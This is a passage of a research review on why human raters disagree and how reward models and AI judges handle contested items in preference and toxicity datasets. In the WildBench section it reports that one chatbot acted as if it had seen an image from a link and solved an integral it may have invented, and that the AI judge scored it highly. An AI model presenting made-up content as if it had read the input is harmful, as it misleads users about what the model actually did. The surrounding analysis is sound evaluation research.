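To find out why raters split, the team read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
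| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Response length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One chatbot listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other replied in 53 words that it depends on the person. Raters also disagreed when requests were unclear, as when a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One chatbot introduced itself as a server and described its strengths, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

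The last row covers false statements and garbled output in the chatbots' answers. Raters can miss an error or differ on how much it matters, so the row is not a count of careless raters.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement reflects differing preferences, and that matters such as length, complexity and the reading of an unclear request influence more than 75% of it. To test the coding, three of them labelled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa was moderate, at 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, but two coders counted as agreeing only if they chose exactly the same set of causes. A measure that gives credit for partial overlap was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders also had to infer the raters' reasons. It's easy to see that one answer is much longer than the other, but harder to know whether that is why the raters disagreed.

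### Whether the dissenters were mistaken

The rate of disagreement can't show whether dissenting raters made mistakes. If everyone in the pool preferred the same answer on every pair, but each rater mistakenly marked the other one 12% of the time, four raters would split on 40% of pairs, about the share in MultiPref.

*RE-PO* (2025) describes a training method that treats dissent on MultiPref as a sign of unreliability. It estimates how reliable each of the 227 raters is and gives less weight to labels from the unreliable ones. It rated most of them as reliable and discounted a sizeable minority. Chatbots trained this way did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, and a different judge gave similar results. These gains show that AI judges prefer the resulting chatbots, but not that the discounted raters were wrong about which answers they preferred.

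Disagreement might also come from differences between groups of raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared MultiPref's experts with its crowd workers. On 2,885 response pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

This does not establish that experts and crowd workers have different preferences. If all four raters came from one pool that split 80/20 on every pair, the two groups would name opposite winners on about 11% of such pairs by chance. Jha's test of three AI judges is better evidence of a difference. All three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowd workers' preferences, but could not test this.

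### How a reward model learns from votes

Many developers use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each answer a number. They then adjust a chatbot to produce answers with high numbers. The usual design, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the rewards of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 0.85 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 70%, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Training adjusts the rewards so that the model assigns high probabilities to the labels people gave.

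If a developer keeps only the majority label, a pair on which raters voted three to one looks the same as a unanimous pair, and training widens the gap between the two responses' scores in both cases. Training on every label avoids this in principle. On a three-to-one pair, the log score is then best when the model gives the majority's choice a 75% probability, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1.

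Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight language model. They measured the average probability that each reward model gave to its preferred answer on held-out pairs. They also gave the same pairs to an AI judge that could declare a tie, and counted how often it picked a winner.

| Test pairs | Number | Reward model trained on majority labels | Reward model trained on every label | AI judge names a winner |
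|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref: no rater opposes the majority's choice | 127 | 78.6% | 66.9% | 73.1% |
| MultiPref: most raters call a tie | 141 | 66.3% | 58.0% | 42.6% |
| MultiPref: diverging | 178 | 79.8% | 66.3% | 73.8% |
| MultiPref: diverging, with clear preferences both ways | 74 | 82.0% | 69.0% | 76.0% |
| HelpSteer2: no rater opposes the majority's choice | 298 | 75.1% | 71.8% | 64.6% |
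| HelpSteer2: most raters call a tie | 117 | 67.3% | 63.1% | 51.9% |
| HelpSteer2: diverging | 147 | 72.2% | 67.8% | 57.3% |
| HelpSteer2: diverging, with clear preferences both ways | 69 | 73.1% | 69.4% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels was as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every label lowered its confidence on both by about the same amount. Its 66% on diverging pairs may be a reasonable forecast, but its 67% on agreed pairs is too low, because nobody opposes the majority on those. The model became less overconfident on average without learning which pairs are contested. Temperature scaling and label smoothing had the same result on ChaosNLI.

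On HelpSteer2, the reward models were three or four points less confident on diverging pairs. The groups are small, and all the reward models come from the same 8B model, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Rewards as distributions

A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot distinguish a pair of answers that raters like equally from a pair that splits raters evenly, because in both cases the two answers should get equal scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict a normal distribution for each answer, whose mean represents how much raters typically like it and whose variance represents how much they disagree about it. In their model, a rater calls a tie when the two rewards differ by less than 0.5, has a slight preference when they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and has a clear preference when they differ by more than 1.5.

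Suppose two answers have the same mean reward. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters call a tie and almost none have a clear preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% call a tie, 23% clearly prefer the first answer, and 23% clearly prefer the second. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases.

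The test of whether a model could identify contested pairs was AUROC, here the chance that a method ranks a randomly drawn diverging pair as more contested than a randomly drawn agreed one. Guessing scores 0.5. The single-number models, with a small reward gap treated as the sign of a contested pair, scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The distributional model scored 0.615 on MultiPref, up from 0.458. On HelpSteer2, a variant that predicts the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, a similar gain of about 0.16. The distributional model picked the preferred answer as often as a standard one did, while the HelpSteer2 variant was about two points less accurate. Even an AUROC of 0.648 is modest, since it means the method puts a diverging pair and an agreed one in the wrong order about 35% of the time.

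*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows why variances are hard to learn from preferences alone. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the probability that A beats B unchanged, so no number of votes for A or B can determine the scale. The fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 determine it because doubling everything would change the predicted share of ties. This may be one reason the model beat an earlier distributional design that learned only from which answer won and scored 0.549 on MultiPref.

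Fang and colleagues add two labels to each answer, recording whether it clears a low and a high bar for quality, and prove that these labels are enough to determine both the mean and the variance. Across four datasets, their models were generally more accurate than standard ones and had better Brier scores. However, the extra labels came from other AI models, so the variance may partly reflect how those models rate answers.

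Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels tended to be worse calibrated than ones trained on the share of raters preferring each answer, but not always. For models trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave a worse Brier score on one benchmark (0.295 against 0.236) and a better one on another (0.194 against 0.209).

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent the ratings of an answer that half the raters love and half hate. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) draws many sample rewards for an answer, and these can form separate clusters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a set of ordinary reward models to match human disagreement, so that if 70% of raters prefer answer A, about 70% of the models do too. The paper proves that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average error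 allowed.

### AI judges on divided pairs

On MultiPref, the AI judge named a winner on 73.8% of the pairs where raters diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call diverging pairs ties. But a tie poorly describes raters who split 70/30, since none of them may think the answers are equal. A judge that picks the majority's answer on such a pair matches most raters, but it would be wrong to report near-certainty. The experiment recorded the judge's verdicts but not its confidence, so we can't tell whether it made that mistake.

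*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar readiness to pick sides. The study tested five models, including GPT-4o, on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. All five often gave neutral answers to the questions, but they called far fewer ties when judging an argument for each side, even though the instructions allowed ties. The instructions also asked them to assess helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so some verdicts may have gone to the better argument, whichever side it took. Radharapu and colleagues add that neutrality isn't always right, since a developer may want a model to take a position on some disputed questions.

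A judge's reluctance to call ties can help when one answer is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5 on 3,662 pairs in which one answer was known to be better, but GPT-5 had scored both equally when rating them separately. When asked to compare the two answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was 78.5% accurate.

Some verdicts depend on little more than the order of the answers. Jha showed three open-weight judges the same pairs of answers in both orders, and the judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of the pairs. Running a judge in both orders reveals these cases, which a single run would miss.

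More recent evidence suggests that a judge's probabilities can reveal disagreement even when its verdicts do not. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) checked human choices on 300 comparisons against the probabilities of a newer judge, gpt-6-luna. Expected agreement between raters rose from 55% where the judge was least confident to 82% where it was most confident. The result may not carry over to a broader pool of raters or to ordinary chatbot data, because the raters were the paper's own authors, who sampled the comparisons to cover the judge's range of confidence evenly.

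### Refusals and clarifying questions

A judge that always picks a side can disadvantage a chatbot that follows a consistent policy on contested requests. A developer might want its chatbot to refuse whenever some users would consider a request unsafe, or to ask what the user means when a request is unclear. Zhang and colleagues examined diverging MultiPref pairs with requests from a dataset on harmlessness. When one answer complied and the other refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both refused, it usually preferred the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help or offered another solution. Refusals that plainly said the chatbot could not comply lost 71% of these comparisons.

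The unclear requests came from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should not simply carry out. The judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of the request and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification.

People dislike refusals too. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons when users voted, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama 3 70B judged. Compared with the average user, these AI judges are too lenient towards ethical refusals. The two findings are compatible because Pasch's data include all kinds of comparisons, while every pair in the other analysis had raters on both sides. A judge can prefer compliance on contested requests and still favour refusals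 more than users do overall.

### Removing, keeping or separating divided items

Zhang and colleagues recommend that general tests of ability use only items on which people largely agree, and that benchmark creators remove divided items or evaluate them separately. They tried this on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests scored by an AI judge. Their distributional reward model read five leading chatbots' answers to each request and estimated how likely raters were to give an answer the lowest or the highest score. They then read the 50 requests with the highest average estimates, the top 5%. In 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another 8 requests were unclear. In 6 of those, a chatbot asked for clarification, and its answer lost in 5.

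The case for removal is strong when a benchmark is meant to measure ability. A chatbot that declines to write a violent scene may still be able to write one, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks skill.

But some flagged items do have a better answer. One of the three requests ranked as most divisive contained a link to a picture of an integral and asked the chatbot to evaluate the integral. GPT-4 Turbo replied that it could not view images and asked the user to type out the integral, and the judge gave it 3 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and worked through an integral, and the judge gave it 8. If Claude had only the link, it made the integral up, and the judge rewarded it for doing so. Removing the request would also remove evidence of a serious fault in the judge.

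Removing diverging pairs also makes judges look better than they are. Suppose a judge matches the majority label on 85% of agreed pairs and 60% of diverging ones. On a dataset where 39% of pairs are diverging, as in MultiPref, its accuracy is 75%. Dropping those pairs raises its accuracy to 85%, though the judge hasn't changed. *When LLMs Disagree* (2025) cites a study by Leonardelli and colleagues that found this effect in offensive-language classifiers, which scored higher on datasets with high agreement and showed weaknesses on ambiguous cases.

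Keeping only the answers on which all raters agree would leave little of some benchmarks. *STABLEVAL* (2026) reports that raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of the answers in MT-Bench, the set of chatbot conversations that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Benchmark creators could require less than unanimity, but the results would then depend on the threshold they chose.

Keeping every item under a majority label also has drawbacks. In the same study, leaving out some raters changed chatbot rankings more when they were based on majority votes than when they came from two methods that account for each rater's reliability. Jha found that using crowd instead of expert labels left a ranking of six chatbots unchanged, but estimated an 86% probability that it would move at least one chatbot in a ranking of ten.

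Reporting agreed and divided items separately avoids most of these problems. Accuracy against the majority label is informative on items where people agree. On divided items, a judge can be scored on how well it predicts the split, which requires dataset creators to publish every rater's label. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes that a series of public competitions, Learning with Disagreements, already compares predicted and observed label shares using the Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Like Baan and colleagues' distribution error, this distance can favour overconfident judges when each item has only a few raters, so the Brier score on individual labels is safer in that case.

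## Toxicity ratings: how the labelling rule changes which judge looks best

Publishing every rater's label shows how the raters split, but records only one answer from each. A rater who thinks a comment could fairly count as either toxic or harmless has to pick one, so the dataset omits the other. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects the choice of a judge. They call an item indeterminate when more than one rating of it is correct. Their code documentation gives three reasons this happens: context is missing, the property is loosely defined, or people disagree more deeply.

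### One answer or every reasonable answer

In a forced-choice task, the rater selects the one option that fits best. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking the rater to select every option that could reasonably apply, which they call a response set. The options in their toxicity task are "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic", where a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". A rater who could go either way on a sarcastic remark ticks both "toxic" and "not toxic" in a response set, but only one of them under forced choice. Because response sets allow several answers, the percentages of raters who accept each option can add up to more than 100%.

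A judge can answer in both formats too, and it may settle its doubts differently from people when it has to give one answer.

### From a rater's view to a recorded label

Guerdan and colleagues model a forced-choice label as the end of a chain. Each rater has a considered view, which is the set of answers that the rater finds reasonable. A lapse of attention may then change the set, and finally the instruction to give one answer makes the rater choose from whatever is left. In symbols,

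O = F(Eθ*)

θ* lists the share of the rater pool that holds each response set. E gives the chance that a rater who holds one set records another by mistake. F gives the chance that a rater with a given set picks each option when only one is allowed. O is the rater distribution we can observe in a forced-choice dataset.

In this example, 100 raters label one comment "toxic" or "not toxic". After careful thought, 20 would accept only "toxic", 40 only "not toxic" and 40 either. These are real differences in how people read the comment. Of the 40 who would accept only "not toxic", 4 click "toxic" by accident. Because the project asks for one answer, the 40 who would accept either label have to choose, and 10 of them choose "toxic".

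| Step | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Raters who accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered views | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| After lapses of attention | 24 | 36 | 40 | 64 |
| After forcing one answer | 34 | 66 | none | 34 |

Most raters in the pool consider "toxic" a reasonable label, yet a clear majority of the labels in the dataset are "not toxic". The lapses added 4 raters to the toxic side, and forcing each rater to give one answer removed 30.

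The model assumes that all raters with the same response set choose each label in it at the same rate. That may be false for toxicity, because undecided raters who belong to a group that a comment insults might choose "toxic" more often than other undecided raters would.

### The same split from two different pools

Suppose that in one pool 30% of raters accept only "toxic" and 70% accept only "not toxic". In another pool, 10% accept only "toxic", 10% accept only "not toxic" and 80% accept either. If a quarter of the raters who accept either again choose "toxic" when forced to pick one label, the second pool also splits 30/70, since 10% + 20% = 30%.

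Raters in the first pool are divided over the comment, while four in five raters in the second agree that it is ambiguous. In the first pool, 30% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, compared with 90% in the second. The two pools have the same rater distribution, so collecting 100 forced-choice labels, as ChaosNLI does, would not distinguish them.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Even if raters never make mistakes, forced-choice labels determine the response sets only when every rater finds exactly one option reasonable. With two options, the labels give one number, the share of raters choosing "toxic", but describing the response sets takes two, such as the share who accept only "toxic" and the share who accept either option. Many combinations of these two shares produce the same forced-choice result.

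### Filtering comments and counting them

The study scores judges on two uses, filtering content and estimating how common toxicity is. A platform that filters content removes a comment if more than a chosen share of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. With a threshold of one half, it would keep the comment in the first pool and remove it in the second. A judge does well if its own response sets lead to the same decisions as the pool's. For estimating how common toxicity is, the target is the share of comments above the threshold, so errors can cancel. A judge that wrongly flags ten comments and wrongly clears ten others still gets the total right.

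Choosing a judge by its agreement with the majority label can give the wrong judge for both uses. Suppose everyone in the pool accepts only "not toxic" on 60 of 100 comments, and the other 40 have the response sets of the second pool above. The majority label is "not toxic" on all 100, but a platform with a threshold of one half should remove those 40.

Suppose one judge accepts only "not toxic" on every comment. It matches the majority label on all 100 comments. As a filter it makes the right decision on 60 of them, and it estimates that no comments are toxic when the true share is 40%. A second judge accepts both answers on the 40 ambiguous comments and, when forced to choose one, picks "toxic". It matches the majority label on only 60 comments, but it filters all 100 correctly and estimates the share exactly. Scoring against the majority label penalizes this judge for how it breaks ties,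 which doesn't affect its value as a filter.

### What the tests on real data found

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected by agreement with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In one comparison, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini. According to the code documentation, it came only fourth in the usual forced-choice ranking, and such reversals were common across tasks.

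An earlier version of the study shows in more detail how a reversal arises. The team tested five commercial models on 200 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity labels. The raters had to choose a single answer, so the team had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They repeated the analysis with different shares. Claude Sonnet 3.5 always agreed best with the majority forced-choice label, because the assumption does not affect that label. The table compares it with Mistral Small, using a threshold of one half.

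| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Sonnet 3.5: correct decisions | Mistral Small: correct decisions | Sonnet 3.5: error in estimated share of toxic comments | Mistral Small: error in estimated share of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 37 points | 94 points |
| 10% | 66% | 26% | 17 points | 74 points |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 9 points | 49 points |
| 30% | 55% | 84% | 42 points | 16 points |
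| 40% | 42% | 100% | 58 points | 1 point |

If the rate is 30%, usual practice selects Sonnet 3.5, whose 55% is about 34% below Mistral Small's 84%.

Mistral Small's success is less impressive than it looks. In every row, its percentage of correct decisions and its error in the estimated share of toxic comments add up to about 100, so nearly all its mistakes must go in the same direction. In the first row it overestimated the share of toxic comments by 94 points, so it must have flagged nearly every comment. As the assumed rate rises, the pool counts nearly every comment as toxic, and a judge that flagged everything would do about as well as Mistral Small. The team also chose unusually contested comments, with equal numbers that 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of raters had called toxic and none that raters had unanimously cleared.

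The ranking therefore depends on a rate that nobody had measured. The team argued that 30% or more is plausible because Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small, the two models closest to the human ratings, had rates of 32% and 44% when asked in both formats. The other three models had rates between 4% and 11%, and how a model resolves uncertain cases is weak evidence of how people do. Raising the assumed rate from zero to just 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments.

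Using response sets did not guarantee a good choice of judge either. Across the 11 tasks of the final version, choosing by the squared error between the judge's and the raters' response-set shares led to much better judges than choosing by forced-choice measures. But in the Civil Comments test, it led to Mistral Small at assumed rates of 0%, 10% and 20%, although Sonnet 3.5 made far more correct decisions at those rates.

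Both practical uses define a toxic comment by response sets, which favors selection methods that use response sets. A platform could reasonably object to that definition. In the second pool above, 90% of raters accept "toxic", but 90% also accept "not toxic", and the filter would still remove the comment. A platform that cares more about leaving speech alone could remove only comments for which few raters accept "not toxic", and a different judge might then be best.

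### How many labels, and how careful

The earlier version also simulated 50 judges on 100 items, so that the true response sets were known. Increasing the number of ratings from one to three per item improved the choice of judge more than any other change tested. With one rating per item, the decision to keep or remove an item differed from the pool's decision on about 30% of items.

Lapses of attention mattered less for choosing a judge than how people and judges resolved their uncertainty. Even when 30% of raters recorded the wrong set, the choice of judge barely got worse, because the lapses affect the human labels with which every judge is compared. But lapses can have a large effect on estimates of how common toxicity is, particularly if raters slip towards "toxic" more often than away from it.

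Projects that already have forced-choice labels don't have to relabel everything. According to the code documentation, about 100 ratings in both formats are enough to reconstruct the response sets reasonably well. For projects that cannot collect these, the documentation recommends comparing the judge with the rater distribution using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. Sonnet 3.5 scored best on that measure at every assumed rate in the Civil Comments test, so the measure also led to the wrong choice at 30% and 40%. It is uncertain whether response sets take raters more effort. They may save raters from having to decide on a yes/no question, but a long list of options may take longer to consider.

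### The best possible judge depends on the score

Even with the labels fixed, an ideal judge's output depends on how agreement is scored. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test of whether a model can replace human raters. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well the model and that rater agree with the remaining ones. The model's advantage probability is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the left-out rater, averaged over raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge reaches the maximum of 1 by always giving the majority vote if agreement is scored by accuracy, or the average rating if it is scored by squared error.

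A comment that 60% of raters call toxic shows why. Suppose a judge answers "toxic" with probability p. Its chance of matching a randomly drawn rater is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest at p = 1. Accuracy therefore rewards ignoring the minority.

The leave-one-out test gives the same answer. Suppose 6 of 10 raters say "toxic", and so does the judge. If the test leaves out one of those 6, the judge and the rater each match 5 of the remaining 9, and the tie counts in the judge's favour. If it leaves out one of the other 4, the judge matches 6 of the remaining 9 and the rater only 3. The judge is at least as good as every rater, so its advantage probability is 1. The same argument works for any majority.

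To compute squared error, we code "toxic" as 1 and "not toxic" as 0. The error is then the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the judge reports the true share of "toxic" labels, here 0.6. A judge that reports 1, which was ideal under accuracy, has an expected error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for a judge that reports 0.6.

The advantage probability does not show this difference. On the same 10 raters, a judge that reports 1 ties with the 6 who said "toxic" and beats the other 4 under squared error too, so its advantage probability is also 1, the maximum. By the theorem, the average rating is a best answer, but on yes/no labels it may not be the only one. Anyone who wants a judge to report how divided people are should compare the judges' errors directly.

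Ties had a visible effect in the paper's test on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5. Of the six models, Mistral 7B had the highest advantage probability (0.62) but the lowest correlation with the raters (0.12). GPT-4o had the highest correlation (0.54) but an advantage probability of only 0.48. This is largely because of the consistency ratings, where the majority rating was 5 for 89% of summaries. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s, while the other models did so about 30% of the time. A toxicity judge could benefit from the same weakness, since on a forum where 95% of comments are harmless, a judge that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare majority labels.

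They also acknowledge that their default test can overlook minority views. In hate speech, a single sensitive rater, often from an underrepresented group, may be the only one who notices that a comment is offensive. They suggest, among other options, giving more weight to such raters or to items that even one rater flags. Each option changes the score and therefore which judge counts as ideal.

### Reporting agreement on clear and contested items

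An average over all items can also hide where a judge fails. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) recommend grouping items by how much the raters agreed and reporting a judge's results for each group. They tested this on several datasets, including MNLI, a sentence-pair corpus that has five labels per pair and supplied part of ChaosNLI. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet. The table gives Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement corrected for chance, and the share of labels that match the majority label.

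| MNLI pairs | Share of pairs | α among raters | α between judge and majority label | Raters' labels matching majority | Judge's verdicts matching majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 88% | 82% |
| All five raters agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 80% | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 60% | 61% |

By α on all pairs together, the judge seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other. But it looks better than people only on pairs they disagree on, and it gives the wrong answer on 11% of pairs where all five raters agree. On SNLI, it was wrong on 20% of the unanimous pairs.

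Elangovan and colleagues attribute the illusion to contested items and demonstrate it with a judge that answers at random. If two raters disagree on a yes/no item, their agreement is zero, but a random answer always matches one of them, so it can't do worse. The more contested items a dataset contains, the better guessing looks compared with people. The α columns also favour the judge because they compare raters with one another but compare the judge with the majority label, which is steadier than one rater's label.

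The unanimous group has a bias in the opposite direction. Its items were chosen because their raters all agreed, but a new rater would sometimes disagree. If a pool splits 90/10 on an item, five raters will be unanimous 59% of the time, and a sixth will dissent one time in ten. Some of the judge's 11% disagreement may therefore reflect views that a minority of people share. A fair comparison would measure how often a new rater disagrees with the same five.

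Correcting for chance can make agreement look too low when one answer dominates, as "not toxic" usually does. In 26 MT-Bench comparisons between two chatbots where the raters were unanimous, GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, yet α was −0.05. The raters had preferred the same chatbot in 92% of these comparisons, so the correction attributed most of the agreement to chance. Elangovan and colleagues consider Randolph's κ, which assumes all labels are equally likely, a better fit for such cases, and it gave 0.77 here.

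On contested items, the choice of human label can change which judge ranks first. Elangovan and colleagues looked at the summaries whose relevance ratings divided three experts most. Of three judges, Mistral Large had the highest rank correlation with the experts' median rating (0.42) and Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest (0.36). When the label was a single expert's rating, Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest correlation (0.22) and Mistral Large had 0.19. These gaps are small and the group contains only about 300 summaries, so the reversal may be chance. The ranking cannot reverse this way on unanimous items, because the median is the same as each expert's rating.

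For ratings that depend on taste or perception, they propose a measure that doesn't need a single gold label. It groups items by their median or majority human rating, pools the human labels in each group, and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them and the judge's labels for the same items. Pooling makes the measure usable with three ratings per item, but it can hide errors on individual items. For example, if a judge swaps its ratings for two summaries in the same group, the measure doesn't change. They therefore recommend reporting it alongside agreement on items where raters were unanimous.

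## Judges trained to predict how a pool of raters will split

A judge can learn to predict how much raters will disagree about an item. Most judges are trained on one verdict per item, usually the majority label, so they learn to give the popular answer as confidently as possible. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues instead trained judges to state the probability that a randomly drawn rater would prefer answer B to answer A.

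### Learning a share from single votes

For pairs with several labels, the model was fine-tuned to write the average of the labels, a share such as 0.7, as text. For pairs with one label, it was trained with reinforcement learning. The judge writes a probability p that the rater chose B and receives the Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if the rater chose A. An answer without a readable number receives a reward of 0.

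The judge has to write its number before it sees the vote. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so if a share q of the pool prefers B, the expected reward is

1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q)

which is highest at p = q. When q is 0.7, a judge that always reports 0.7 earns 0.79 on average. One that wavers between 0.5 and 0.9 earns only 0.75, although its reports average 0.7.

The judge is trained on one vote for each of thousands of pairs, not on the share of raters who prefer each response. Its best report is the average vote over the pairs that it cannot distinguish. A report of 70% can therefore come from a divided pool or from a judge that cannot predict which response a unanimous pool prefers. Li and colleagues call the uncertainty that their judges report aleatoric rather than epistemic, but the Brier reward is highest at 70% in both cases.

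### Ten votes on 5,000 pairs or one vote on 50,000

Li and colleagues gave fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the same budget of 50,000 labels. Fine-tuning used 5,000 pairs of answers with ten labels each, while reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one label each. The requests came from JudgeLM, a collection of 105,000 requests with answers from 11 open models. The judges started from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two small open-weight models from 2024. The test set had 1,000 pairs with ten labels each.

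In the table, squared error is the average squared gap between the judge's probability and the share of the ten votes. Agreement is measured against the majority label.

| Judge | Gemma: squared error | Gemma: agreement | Gemma: ECE | Qwen: squared error | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, states a probability | 0.1255 | 77.7% | 0.1183 | 0.1823 | 67.2% | 0.1846 |
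| Untrained, reasons first | 0.1065 | 78.9% | 0.0869 | 0.1571 | 72.4% | 0.1693 |
| Untrained, label probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 80.7% | 0.0827 | 0.1173 | 74.0% | 0.1529 |
| Fine-tuned on shares | 0.0972 | 83.1% | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 82.6% | 0.1341 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.0934 | 85.5% | 0.1141 | 0.1192 | 82.4% | 0.1472 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 87.1% | 0.0879 | 0.0893 | 85.8% | 0.1015 |

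The Brier reward gave the best squared error and agreement for both models, but the forecasts were still rough. A squared error of 0.0764 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. Ten votes give a noisy estimate of the share, but that noise adds at most 0.025 to the squared error, so the judge's own typical miss was at least 23 points.

Li and colleagues conclude that a labeling budget is better spent on single labels for many pairs than on many labels for few pairs. Kohli's experiment on ChaosNLI did not answer that question because it kept the number of pairs fixed. Li and colleagues' main comparison changes both the training method and the labels, so they also trained Qwen with reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. That judge beat the untrained one but did worse than the judge trained on 50,000 single votes, which supports their explanation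 that variety matters more than precise labels.

Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers. When asked for a probability, Qwen gave the same verdict in both orders on 50% of pairs before training and on 90% after training with the Brier reward. The training data included every pair in both orders.

### Why temperature scaling had the lower ECE

On Gemma, the best trained judge had a slightly higher expected calibration error (0.0879) than temperature scaling (0.0827) and the untrained judge that reasoned first. But its predictions were closer to the raters' actual split, and it matched the majority more often.

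Li and colleagues argue that calibration error shrinks as a judge's forecasts approach the rater distribution. That is true if the labels are individual votes, but they computed ECE against the majority label from the ten votes on each test pair and dropped the ties. A judge that predicted the vote shares perfectly would therefore look underconfident, like the oracle that Baan and colleagues built. ECE here can't show which judge comes closest to the raters, and a gap of half a point on at most 1,000 pairs may be chance. Li and colleagues could have drawn one of the ten votes at random for each pair, as Tao and colleagues do.

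Squared error against the raters' shares is the better measure. On Gemma, training reduced it only modestly compared with temperature scaling (0.0764 against 0.0839). Training did more to improve Gemma's verdicts, which temperature scaling cannot change. Qwen gained more than Gemma on both measures.

### Brier and log rewards

The Brier and log rewards are both highest when a judge predicts the true share, but judges trained with the log reward did worse on every measure in the table. Li and colleagues suspect that the log reward's heavy penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable. If a judge raises its probability for the wrong answer from 90% to 99%, the log penalty doubles, while the Brier penalty grows by about a fifth.

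Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events, using five different proper scoring rules as rewards. On 965 new questions, the Brier and log rewards gave almost the same Brier score (0.1648 and 0.1653, against 0.1861 before training), but the log reward gave a lower ECE (0.043 against 0.057). A rule that puts most of its weight on errors near 50% gave an ECE of 0.095, not much better than the 0.110 before training. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences are uncertain.

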